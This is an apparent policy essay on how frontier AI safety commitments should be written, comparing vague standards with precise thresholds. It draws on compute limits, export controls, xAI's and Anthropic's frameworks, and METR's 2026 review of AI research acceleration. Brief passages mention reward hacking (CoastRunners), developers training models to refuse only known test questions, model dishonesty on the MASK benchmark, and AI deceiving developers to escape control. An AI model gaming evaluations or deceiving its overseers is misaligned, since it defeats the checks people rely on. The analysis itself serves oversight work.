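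The calculation also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model could contribute to a disaster with a loss of 10,000. Three more months of testing would settle the matter, but the delay would mean a loss of 50. Releasing the model now carries an expected loss of 200, so the company should wait. If it could withdraw the model when the tests came back and so limit the damage to 1,000, the expected loss would be 20, and it should release the model immediately. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen.

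Holding a model back keeps open the choice to release it later, a benefit economists call option value. A strict rule that later proves excessive causes some delay, but a lenient rule that proves wrong may allow harm that nobody can repair. This favours a firm, cautious rule now, with the option of relaxing it, over an open standard that might allow an irreversible release.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. A developer that waits may lose ground to a rival with weaker safeguards, and people who would have benefited from the model go without it in the meantime. A strict interim rule is therefore easiest to justify when the wait is short and will produce an answer. A rule that halts work until some unspecified science matures causes much greater losses, and the company will be under pressure to drop it.

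Catastrophic risk also weakens the usual argument that a standard improves with use. Judges have refined the law of negligence over many accidents, but nobody wants to refine the meaning of "significantly help" that way, because the first really informative case would be an attack. Developers have to learn from tests and near misses instead, and they can commission tests under either a rule or a standard.

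### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly from GovAI, is the fullest application of this literature to AI. It considers what the law should require of frontier developers and how specific the requirements should be, using "principles" to mean standards. It recommends that lawmakers begin with broad requirements, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply. Governments should urgently build their own expertise, and the requirements should probably become more specific as good practice emerges. A few could be rules from the start, such as a list of the kinds of information about a model that developers must report.

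Regulation doesn't always become more specific over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules for power plants, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the rules had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues see an important difference between nuclear power and AI. The American military developed nuclear technology first, so the early regulators knew more than the companies did, which is not true of AI.

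The advice depends on seven assumptions, and the group concedes that someone who rejects any of them might prefer to rely more on rules.

| Assumption | What the group infers from it |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Requirements must be adaptable, and regulators need discretion |
| Many safety practices are still new | Prescribing particular practices now would probably not make AI safe enough without also blocking good uses |
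| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles encourage them to, while prescribed measures would discourage it |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Somebody must oversee them closely; whether this favours rules or principles is unclear |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should carry the burden of finding adequate practices |
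| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Principles are more feasible |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | The vagueness of principles is tolerable |

The assumption about risk has held up very well, as Astra's quick rise to Critical shows. But rapid change makes some rules riskier than others. It can quickly make a fixed test score meaningless, while a requirement to test every six months can remain useful through a great deal of progress.

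Some safety practices are no longer new. By July 2026 Anthropic had been running its classifiers for more than a year, but it had given up writing its tests in advance. Safeguards against misuse look readier for rules than triggers do. The group's approach allows for this difference because it would set the level of detail separately for each requirement.

Developers do invent many of the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model to give the answers people prefer, which they credit to OpenAI. But METR, which is not a developer, introduced the idea of the frameworks. Developers' role in inventing safeguards is also a reason to avoid only rules that prescribe a method, because those discourage better methods. Rules that fix a result leave the method open. Schuett and colleagues themselves suggest setting objectives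 such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

The laws passed so far are consistent with the view that regulators know too little to write the details. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, although legislators may also have wanted to avoid burdening the industry. It is less clear whether regulators can judge practices they could not have prescribed. Montana's juries did something like this when they convicted Rudy Stanko, although no official could say what speed would have been lawful. But a jury can understand a narrow, hilly road. Anthropic itself was unsure about Claude Opus 4, and an official with less access to the model would have had little ground for overruling the company either way. A regulator could still catch a flagrant failure, such as a developer doing no testing.

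When the group discussed legal uncertainty, it had in mind a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. The companies with published frameworks now include Cohere and Magic, which cannot absorb legal costs as easily as Google can. But under a voluntary framework, most of the uncertainty falls on outsiders, as the comparison with Montana showed.

The group says it is undecided about incentives. Companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle might need rules, but they might also game the rules. The group's example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A developer facing a fixed set of biology questions could similarly train its model to refuse just those questions.

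Schuett and colleagues argue that, in general, when a company's interests diverge sharply from the public's, regulators will often do better to prescribe specific behaviour or to closely oversee how the company applies principles. Their case for starting with principles relies on close oversight, so it holds only where someone can provide it.

### The company as judge of its own promise

Schuett and colleagues wrote for lawmakers, who have authority over the companies they regulate. In their scheme, legislation is the most abstract layer, regulations add detail, and specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization add more. They decide who should supply the detail partly by asking how well the higher level can oversee the lower. A company that makes a voluntary commitment has no higher level overseeing it, since it drafts the text, applies it and can amend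 it.

The argument for writing frontier safety commitments as standards runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can say today which tests and safeguards will suit a model that does not exist yet.
2. Once the model exists, somebody will know much more about it.
3. That person will use the knowledge to serve the purpose of the commitment.
4. If that person gets it wrong, somebody else can find out and correct the mistake.
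5. The commitment should therefore leave its content open until the model exists.

The premises about knowledge apply to company frameworks as well as to law, and the second premise is even stronger for companies. Anthropic can run any test it likes on Claude, whereas a judge learns about a road from witnesses.

The argument fails at its premise about purpose. A judge in a speeding case has no stake in the outcome, but the executives who decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient also answer for the company's revenue and competitive position. This matters even if they are honest, because "sufficient" has no precise threshold, the evidence is usually mixed, and a team that has worked for months towards a launch will find the reassuring reading easier to believe. Slightly more generous readings at each release could add up to a large change that nobody decided to make.

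Mistakes go uncorrected for a related reason. A court publishes its reasons, and the losing side can appeal, but outsiders who disagree with a developer often lack the evidence to show that it was wrong.

Standards lose another traditional advantage when no independent judge applies them. Kaplow notes that vagueness can help prevent fraud, since a tax evader who cannot predict how a court will read the law has trouble planning around it. Uncertain liability may even make people too careful, as when doctors order needless tests for fear of malpractice suits. Both effects depend on someone else deciding what the standard means. A company that interprets its own vague promise does not face that uncertainty, so the vagueness gives it no reason to be extra careful.

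In the invented figures, one biased decision is enough to reverse the comparison. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in two of sixteen decisions, because its drafter could not foresee everything, and each wrong answer adds 30 to the total cost. The rule's total rises from 116 to 176. A standard applied by a perfect judge produces no mistakes and its total stays at 164, so the standard is better. But if the company applies the standard itself and wrongly resolves just one doubtful case in its own favour, the standard's total rises to 194 and the rule is better.

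Companies sometimes decide against their own convenience, as Anthropic did over Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did over Astra. These cases are evidence against the view that a company will always interpret its own text to suit itself. They are also the cases most likely to become public, because a company that gives itself the benefit of the doubt takes no special step, which leaves outsiders much less to notice.

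A company applies its own rules too, and can rewrite any it dislikes, but a rule leaves it less to decide than a standard does. If the text requires testing every six months, the company only has to determine whether six months have passed. It can amend the number, but readers can then compare the versions, whereas under a standard, as Kaplow observes, change may occur implicitly.

Another defence of standards is that a safety framework resembles a licence more than a speeding law. The developer applies the standard before releasing the model, when it can still change course and nobody has been hurt. This is an advantage over negligence law. Kaplow accepts that for licences it may not matter much whether the content is settled early or late, because the decision comes before the effects in either case. However, licence applicants don't usually decide their own applications, as developers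 do under these frameworks.

Defenders of standards can accept all of this and reply that the company needs a better judge, who could come from inside the company, from outside reviewers or from government.

An internal board or safety committee has the best information and may have the power to stop a launch, but its weak point is independence. The two people who made the final decision under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both worked for the company. Even directors with a formal duty to look beyond profit may have limited power. Schuett and colleagues cite a May 2024 article in *The Economist* in which two former members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. Both had been on the board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. A committee can still be useful for smaller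 decisions, particularly if it has to write down its reasons before it knows how much a delay would cost.

Outside reviewers have less at stake in the launch than the company does, but they depend on it for access. A reviewer who only gives advice provides some of the missing correction, because the company must at least hear objections. To replace the company as judge, the reviewer would need to see the same evidence and make findings the company could not set aside. How close reviewers have come to this varies between developers.

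Regulators could have the independence and the power, and Schuett and colleagues want them to have the information as well. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying a new model. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Regulators with the power to correct a company's practices would provide the judge that the legal argument depends on.

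So far, legislators have built only part of this. SB 53 lets someone other than the developer ask whether it kept its commitments, which is an improvement, but the developer still chooses what those commitments say. A developer that expects officials to hold it to its text has a reason to write the text loosely. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers could meet a broad legal principle by adopting a good safety framework, and this works if the framework supplies the detail that the principle lacks. If the framework is also a standard, neither one fixes the content in advance, and the company's own reading is likely to prevail until a regulator knows enough to reject it.

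## How precise thresholds go out of date

A precise threshold leaves a company less room to interpret its own promise, but the number stays fixed while models, tests and training methods change. A rule is worth the effort of drafting only if it lasts, so drafters need to know what usually makes rules obsolete and whether anybody will notice when it happens.

The Institute for Law and AI calls the general problem governance misspecification, which its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines as a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on proxy terms or metrics. The name comes from AI safety research, where "specification" means telling a system what its designers want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that a boat had to finish the course to score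 well. The system instead learned to score more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same power-ups repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

In Schauer's example, legislators who set a driving age know it will not fit everybody. The Institute is more concerned with rules that fit well at first and later go out of date. A ban on vehicles in a park may cause no trouble for decades, until people start to fly drones there.

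### Export limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers so that countries it distrusted could not use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 any machine above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The government then raised the limit six times.

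| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 | 1.6, 1.4 and 3.0 times |

The limit rose 436-fold over nine years, doubling about once a year. The Clinton administration kept raising it because manufacturers abroad were selling ever faster commercial machines. The old limits cost American companies sales, while foreign buyers could get similar computers elsewhere.

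In the late 1990s, buyers became able to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so they could exceed any limit using parts that were each below it. The government kept the MTOPS controls until 2006, when it replaced them with controls based on a different measure of performance. According to the Institute, for nearly seven years the MTOPS number bore no significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

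Officials could set a new limit when machines got faster. That did not work for clusters, because the speed of a single machine was no longer the right measure. A high limit would have allowed the export of the machines used to build clusters, and a limit low enough to block those machines would have banned the export of ordinary computers.

### How a trigger stops working

The quantity used in a trigger can become a worse measure of danger even when nobody is trying to get around the trigger. This happened to the MTOPS limit as commercial computers got faster, and it happens to limits on training compute as training methods improve.

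A test can also saturate. Imagine that a company gives its models 100 questions on laboratory work and treats any score below 70 as evidence that a model cannot help a novice much. The test is useful while models score 40 or 60. Once every new model scores above 95, the company can no longer use it to clear any model, or to tell whether a new model is slightly better or far better than the last one. Anthropic's tests for automated AI research saturated in this way. Raising the limit from 70 to 98 would not help much, because the last few questions may be ambiguous or wrong. Gasser (2026) observes in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the usual response is to build a better benchmark each time, as if every saturated test were a separate technical fault. Gasser thinks the fault is in the whole arrangement, since any measure degrades once developers optimise for it.

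Sometimes people reach the same result by a route that the drafter did not consider. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and passed a law that added a royalty to their price. The law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The tape recorders never caught on. When the record companies' trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from a hard drive, the court ruled that the law did not cover the player. The judges acknowledged that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

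AI developers have several ways to build more capable models without exceeding a limit on training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so much of their computing happens after training, where the limit does not count it.

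Finally, developers may aim at the measure itself. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800, which were still of significant use for training advanced models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gasser notes that developers now organise whole development pipelines around standardised tests and safety audits. A model's score on a well-known test may therefore rise faster than the ability the test was supposed to measure.

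A drafter can prepare for some of these failures better than others. Steady drift is predictable, so the limit can include a schedule of changes or a date for review. Whoever runs the tests can easily see saturation as it happens. New routes are harder to prepare for because they usually depend on inventions that the drafter has not heard of. Corrections also do little to stop a company from optimising for the measure, because the company will adapt to each one.

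### The arithmetic of compute thresholds

Laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. According to another of the Institute's articles, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, compute is attractive because capability tends to increase with it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk that legislators care about.

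Suppose that in 2023 a model needed 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) in training to acquire some dangerous ability, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold every year. By 2026 the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24. The European Union presumes that a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and so to need extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer could therefore train a model with the dangerous ability using little more than a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

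A later estimate of the gain is sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 216 in three years, to about 4.6 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

| Year | Operations needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
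| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

The model falls below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. It falls below California's threshold of 10^26 operations as soon as training methods improve at all.

The result depends on the starting point, which is invented. If the ability had needed 10^27 operations in 2023, the slower rate would reduce the requirement to 3.7 × 10^25 by 2026, which is above the EU's line but below California's. The faster rate would reduce it to below both. The calculation also assumes that the computation needed for one dangerous skill falls as fast as it does for AI performance in general, which might not be true of a skill that depends on scarce data. There is little doubt about the direction, though. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of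 training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, an average of nearly fourfold a year. Cheaper computing and better methods both contributed.

Meanwhile, the same threshold catches more models each year because developers keep using more compute. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado writes that no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that figure in a 2023 executive order. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold can therefore become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time, covering a growing number of models, many of them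 unremarkable by then, while missing small models that have the ability the drafter feared.

Whether officials should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. It should rise as the leading models grow if it is meant to pick them out, but fall by a factor of three to six each year if it is meant to mark a dangerous ability. The European Commission has said its threshold is meant to "single out the most advanced models", which argues for raising it. But the name of the legal category, "systemic risk", suggests that the threshold is meant to mark dangerous abilities, and each increase would make it worse at that.

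### Where the legal thresholds stand

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted the same thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

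European officials have known for some time that their threshold is out of date. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

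The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the presumption at 10^25. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that six days later the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. She calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and thinks it also makes an exceptional regime less targeted. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. That would tie the trigger more closely to the danger, but capability tests saturate, and developers can train for them. The definition would probably need updating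 more often than a compute threshold does, and outsiders would find it harder to check.

The EU's position is also better than the arithmetic suggests, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This standard covers some of what the threshold misses, but only if officials learn that the smaller model exists and find out what it can do. SB 53 instead relies on an annual reassessment of its definition.

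### A deadline missed by three days

Some of the numbers in companies' own frameworks have also gone out of date. Anthropic's three-month testing interval was a proxy for how much a model might improve between tests. That changes little in a few days, so the three-day overrun is very unlikely to have made anyone less safe.

The six-month interval that replaced it leaves more time for careful testing, but it may become too long. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months. If growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, it quadruples in six months, and in 2025 Anthropic treated a fourfold rise as enough on its own to require full testing. The company could then meet every deadline even though twice as much progress happened between rounds of tests. Anthropic's compute trigger was a sensible backstop against this, as long as its estimates of effective compute were good.

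### xAI's limits on answers

The numerical limits in xAI's 2025 framework apply to how a model responds to questions. Besides the 1 in 20 limit on restricted questions, xAI set one for the risk of people losing control of a model. Under that limit, fewer than 1 in 2 responses may be dishonest on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether it contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

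The limit on restricted questions measures only how often the model answers them, so a model can learn much more biology without its score changing. A model that still answers 4% of the questions stays within the limit, but each answer may be much more useful to an attacker, which makes the limit looser as the model improves.

One in twenty may not be a low rate, either. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real refusals are probably not independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time. An outsider can't tell from the rate alone whether this is happening.

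The MASK limit is more puzzling. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Lying because a prompt gives the model a reason to is also quite different from deceiving its developers to escape their control.

Because the 1 in 20 figure isn't linked to a threat scenario, an omission the Future of Life Institute criticised, it is also hard to say whether the figure has gone out of date. The Institute for Law and AI recommends that drafters acknowledge when they are using a proxy and explain the purpose in the text of the rule, partly so that people do not start to treat the proxy as an end. If xAI had added a sentence about which attackers it had in mind and what they could do with one answer in twenty, reviewers would have had something to compare the number with.

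### Why loose limits last longer

Drafters hear about a limit that has become too tight, because a company breaches it, has to delay a launch or gets complaints from customers. If the limit becomes too loose instead, every company complies easily, and the people it no longer protects have no reason to suspect anything until the harm happens.

A framework might have ten numerical limits, five of which become too tight over two years and five too loose. If the company hears complaints only about the tight ones and relaxes them to fit current conditions, five limits will still be too loose and none too tight. The framework as a whole will then be weaker than its drafters intended, even though the company had a good reason for every change.

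The supercomputer controls followed this pattern. The government raised the limit six times when it obstructed American exporters, but took nearly seven years to replace a measure that computer clusters had made useless. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars followed the first half of the pattern. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle included cars with automatic collision avoidance, which would have effectively banned most new models. The legislature soon had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition.

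The same pressure can change a bill before it becomes law. In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second clause would have kept up with better training methods. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the clause would have covered models trained with as few as about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026. Some stakeholders argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and after several rounds of amendment the clause had been replaced by a requirement that the training run cost more than $100 million. That requirement protects developers if the compute threshold becomes too strict.

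The cost floor would have loosened the law as compute became cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of compute halved every two years, then by 2028 the law would have covered only runs above 4 × 10^26. The final version would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but changing the $100 million would have required a new statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In March 2026, New York's legislators broadened the RAISE Act by removing a cost floor and narrowed it by removing a provision that covered distilled models.

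Officials have also sometimes noticed a loose limit and tightened it. In October 2023, a year after the first controls on AI chips, the Commerce Department extended them to Nvidia's A800 and H800. It waived the usual thirty-day wait, and the new rule took effect less than a week after the announcement. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In practice, extending the controls took a year, still much faster than the response to clusters.

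The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it would never technically be in orbit. The United States noticed quickly, since the missile could evade its early warning radar, and improved its warning systems. In 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named such weapons.

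People do sometimes notice that a limit is too loose. The record companies noticed the Rio, and experts widely regarded the MTOPS controls as ineffective years before they ended. Unlike the record companies, the Commerce Department had the power to change the rule. Nvidia also sold its chips openly, so officials could see how close they came to the limit. A company with a voluntary safety framework has both the information and the power to tighten a limit, but it gains little in the short run from doing so. The public would gain, but it usually lacks the information.

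Regulators don't always relax a threshold that has become too strict. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher EU threshold, but a year later it had not changed. The Commission could change the threshold through a simpler procedure than passing a new law, but it preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules then under way.

### In defence of the number

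One way to make a threshold less likely to go out of date is to set it closer to the harm it is meant to prevent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for compute, capability and risk. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. American aviation uses one, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That figure appears in a regulator's document from 1988, and aircraft designs can change completely without making it obsolete.

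Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risks nearly that well, however, and a risk threshold would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. For the time being, the three researchers would use risk estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and capability thresholds to decide when a developer must add safeguards. They call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but would use it as an initial filter to find models that need a closer look, because developers can measure and forecast it easily.

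A threshold that only triggers an examination of the model can stay low for a long time, because catching a harmless model wastes just a few weeks of an evaluator's time and nobody will lobby very hard to raise it. The EU's threshold carries legal duties and, since August 2026, possible large fines, which helps explain why governments with local AI companies want it higher. Drafters who expect a proxy to go out of date should attach only light consequences to it and base heavier ones on a more direct measure of the danger.

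An outdated number is also easier to spot than outdated vague wording. Anyone who knows a compute threshold, its date and roughly how fast training methods improve can work out that a threshold from 2023 no longer means what it did. Critics of the EU's threshold have all three pieces of information. For the same reason, the Institute for Law and AI could say roughly when the MTOPS limit stopped working. Vague clauses can also become too loose, but the change may be implicit, as Kaplow observed, and leave no old figure to compare with the new practice.

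This advantage depends on what the company publishes. The EU's limit uses a quantity that means the same thing to everyone, but xAI's limit depends on questions that only xAI can see. An outsider can read the 1 in 20 limit and the date on the framework, but cannot tell whether the questions still cover the most dangerous knowledge or whether xAI has replaced them with easier ones.

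## Why qualitative judgments are hard to check from outside

xAI could show an auditor its restricted questions tomorrow, and the auditor could count how many the model answers. Anthropic could just as easily open its files on whether Claude "significantly helps" a novice to make a weapon, but somebody who read every page might still not know whether the company had judged correctly. Two careful people can read the same evidence and disagree, so disclosure alone can't settle the question.

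### Knowing something and proving it

In contract theory, economists distinguish what people know from what they can prove. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore describe a buyer and a seller who sign a contract before they know what the goods will be worth to the buyer or cost the seller to make. Both learn these things later, but neither can prove them to a court, so the information is called observable but not verifiable. A clause that lowers the price if the buyer turns out to value the goods less would be useless, because a judge could not tell who was right if the two disagreed. This is partly why people write contracts about weights and delivery dates, even when they care more about quality.

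The public is in a worse position than Hart and Moore's buyer, who at least knows when he has had a bad deal and can refuse the next one. If a developer judged its own model too generously, the people at risk could not tell, let alone prove it to anyone else.

In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), the law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis treat verifiability as largely a matter of cost. Parties can put more effort into drafting a contract or into proving their case later. A contract might require a supplier to put ten engineers on a project, which is easy to prove but only roughly measures how hard the supplier tried. It might instead require "best efforts", which lets a court choose the evidence afterwards, when it is clearer which evidence is informative. Vague wording can therefore be sensible when a neutral court will choose the evidence, but under a safety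 framework the company chooses it.

Scott and Triantis also point out that drafters can decide who has to prove what. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this by counting a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise. Outsiders can more easily check whether the company has shown this than whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic said it had not ruled out the danger for Claude Opus 4, and that statement was enough for outsiders to know that the threshold counted as crossed.

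The case of Claude Opus 4 also shows that the contract theorists' distinction leaves out a common situation. Hart and Moore's buyer and seller both know the truth, but Anthropic itself was unsure. Frontier developers often have plenty of private evidence that doesn't settle the question.

### What a second opinion requires

To check a developer's judgment, an outsider needs the evidence behind it, including results the developer chose not to emphasise. A summary is not enough, because the developer has already decided what to include.

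The checker also has to agree with the company about what results would settle the question. Suppose an outside biologist and a company biologist both accept that a model raised novices' success rate at some laboratory task from 10% to 20%. One may call that significant because the rate doubled, while the other may call it insignificant because four in five novices still failed. More data on the same task would not resolve their disagreement.

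An independent checker has to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and to publish it. A reviewer who can reach one but not publish it is useful to the company, which may act on the advice, but the public learns nothing from the reviewer's silence.

A single outside opinion, however well informed, doesn't show whether the criteria constrained the reviewer's judgment or the reviewer simply had a view. Testing this means giving the same file to a second reviewer, as in Diver's experiment with hypothetical cases. But two reviewers can often agree by chance. Suppose each examines 100 models and finds 90 of them below a threshold. Even if neither looked at the evidence, they would be expected to agree on about 82 models, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agreed on 85, they would have closed only a sixth of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Most models that developers assess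 are probably below most thresholds, so a reviewer's agreement with the developer is weak evidence until reviewers have also agreed about some difficult cases.

### Two years of progress in one

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, should be much easier to check than "significantly help" because it contains a number. Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects research fast enough to make two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the fear that AI which greatly speeds up its own development could suddenly produce extreme and risky abilities. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours about recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), Anthropic plans to have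 made its models much harder to steal by the time it reaches this threshold, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR also read a private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

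The public statement was true of 1.97, but it would also have been true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private version was also less certain than the public one. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and was described as more likely too high than too low, but that it also included the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

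In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

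The part of the threshold about expectations makes this worse. If a company measured 1.97 and thought its next model would help its researchers even slightly more, it would expect to pass 2 soon. Anthropic could reply that it thought 1.97 was probably too high. But an expectation is about as hard to verify as anything in a safety framework, because it is what a few people believe about models that nobody outside the company has seen. METR did get Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, but readers of the August report had only the sentence about a factor of two.

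### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and the staff responsible for them. Its main published evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from scores on many benchmarks, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted the index's growth before and after October 2025 and found that it grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez says METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

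METR separates that figure from its overall view. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They drew on all kinds of evidence, and some disagreement remained within the team.

Anthropic's own publications had given lower numbers in the weeks before. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5, a later model, gave 1.7. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez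 describes, got a lower figure from the same scores. He argued that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump, and that progress was only 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump.

| Estimate | Where it comes from | Is it 2 or more? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Ord, from the benchmark scores, treating Mythos as a single jump | No |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Unclear |
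| 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | No |
| 1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | METR, benchmark index since October 2025, with unreleased models | Possibly |
| 1.97 | METR, from one leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | Barely not |
| About 2, perhaps 1.3 to 3 | Most METR staff on the project, weighing all the evidence | Roughly |

It is possible that none of these people made a mistake. They counted different models, used different indicators, or disagreed about how to treat one unusual model. Judging by this spread, the threshold sets a number but leaves most of the procedure to whoever does the measuring.

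The choice of baseline alone can decide the judgment. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. METR concedes that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If 12 points a year is a fairer baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.6. If the latest models are improving faster still and the current rate is 21 points a year, the ratio on the original baseline is 2.1.

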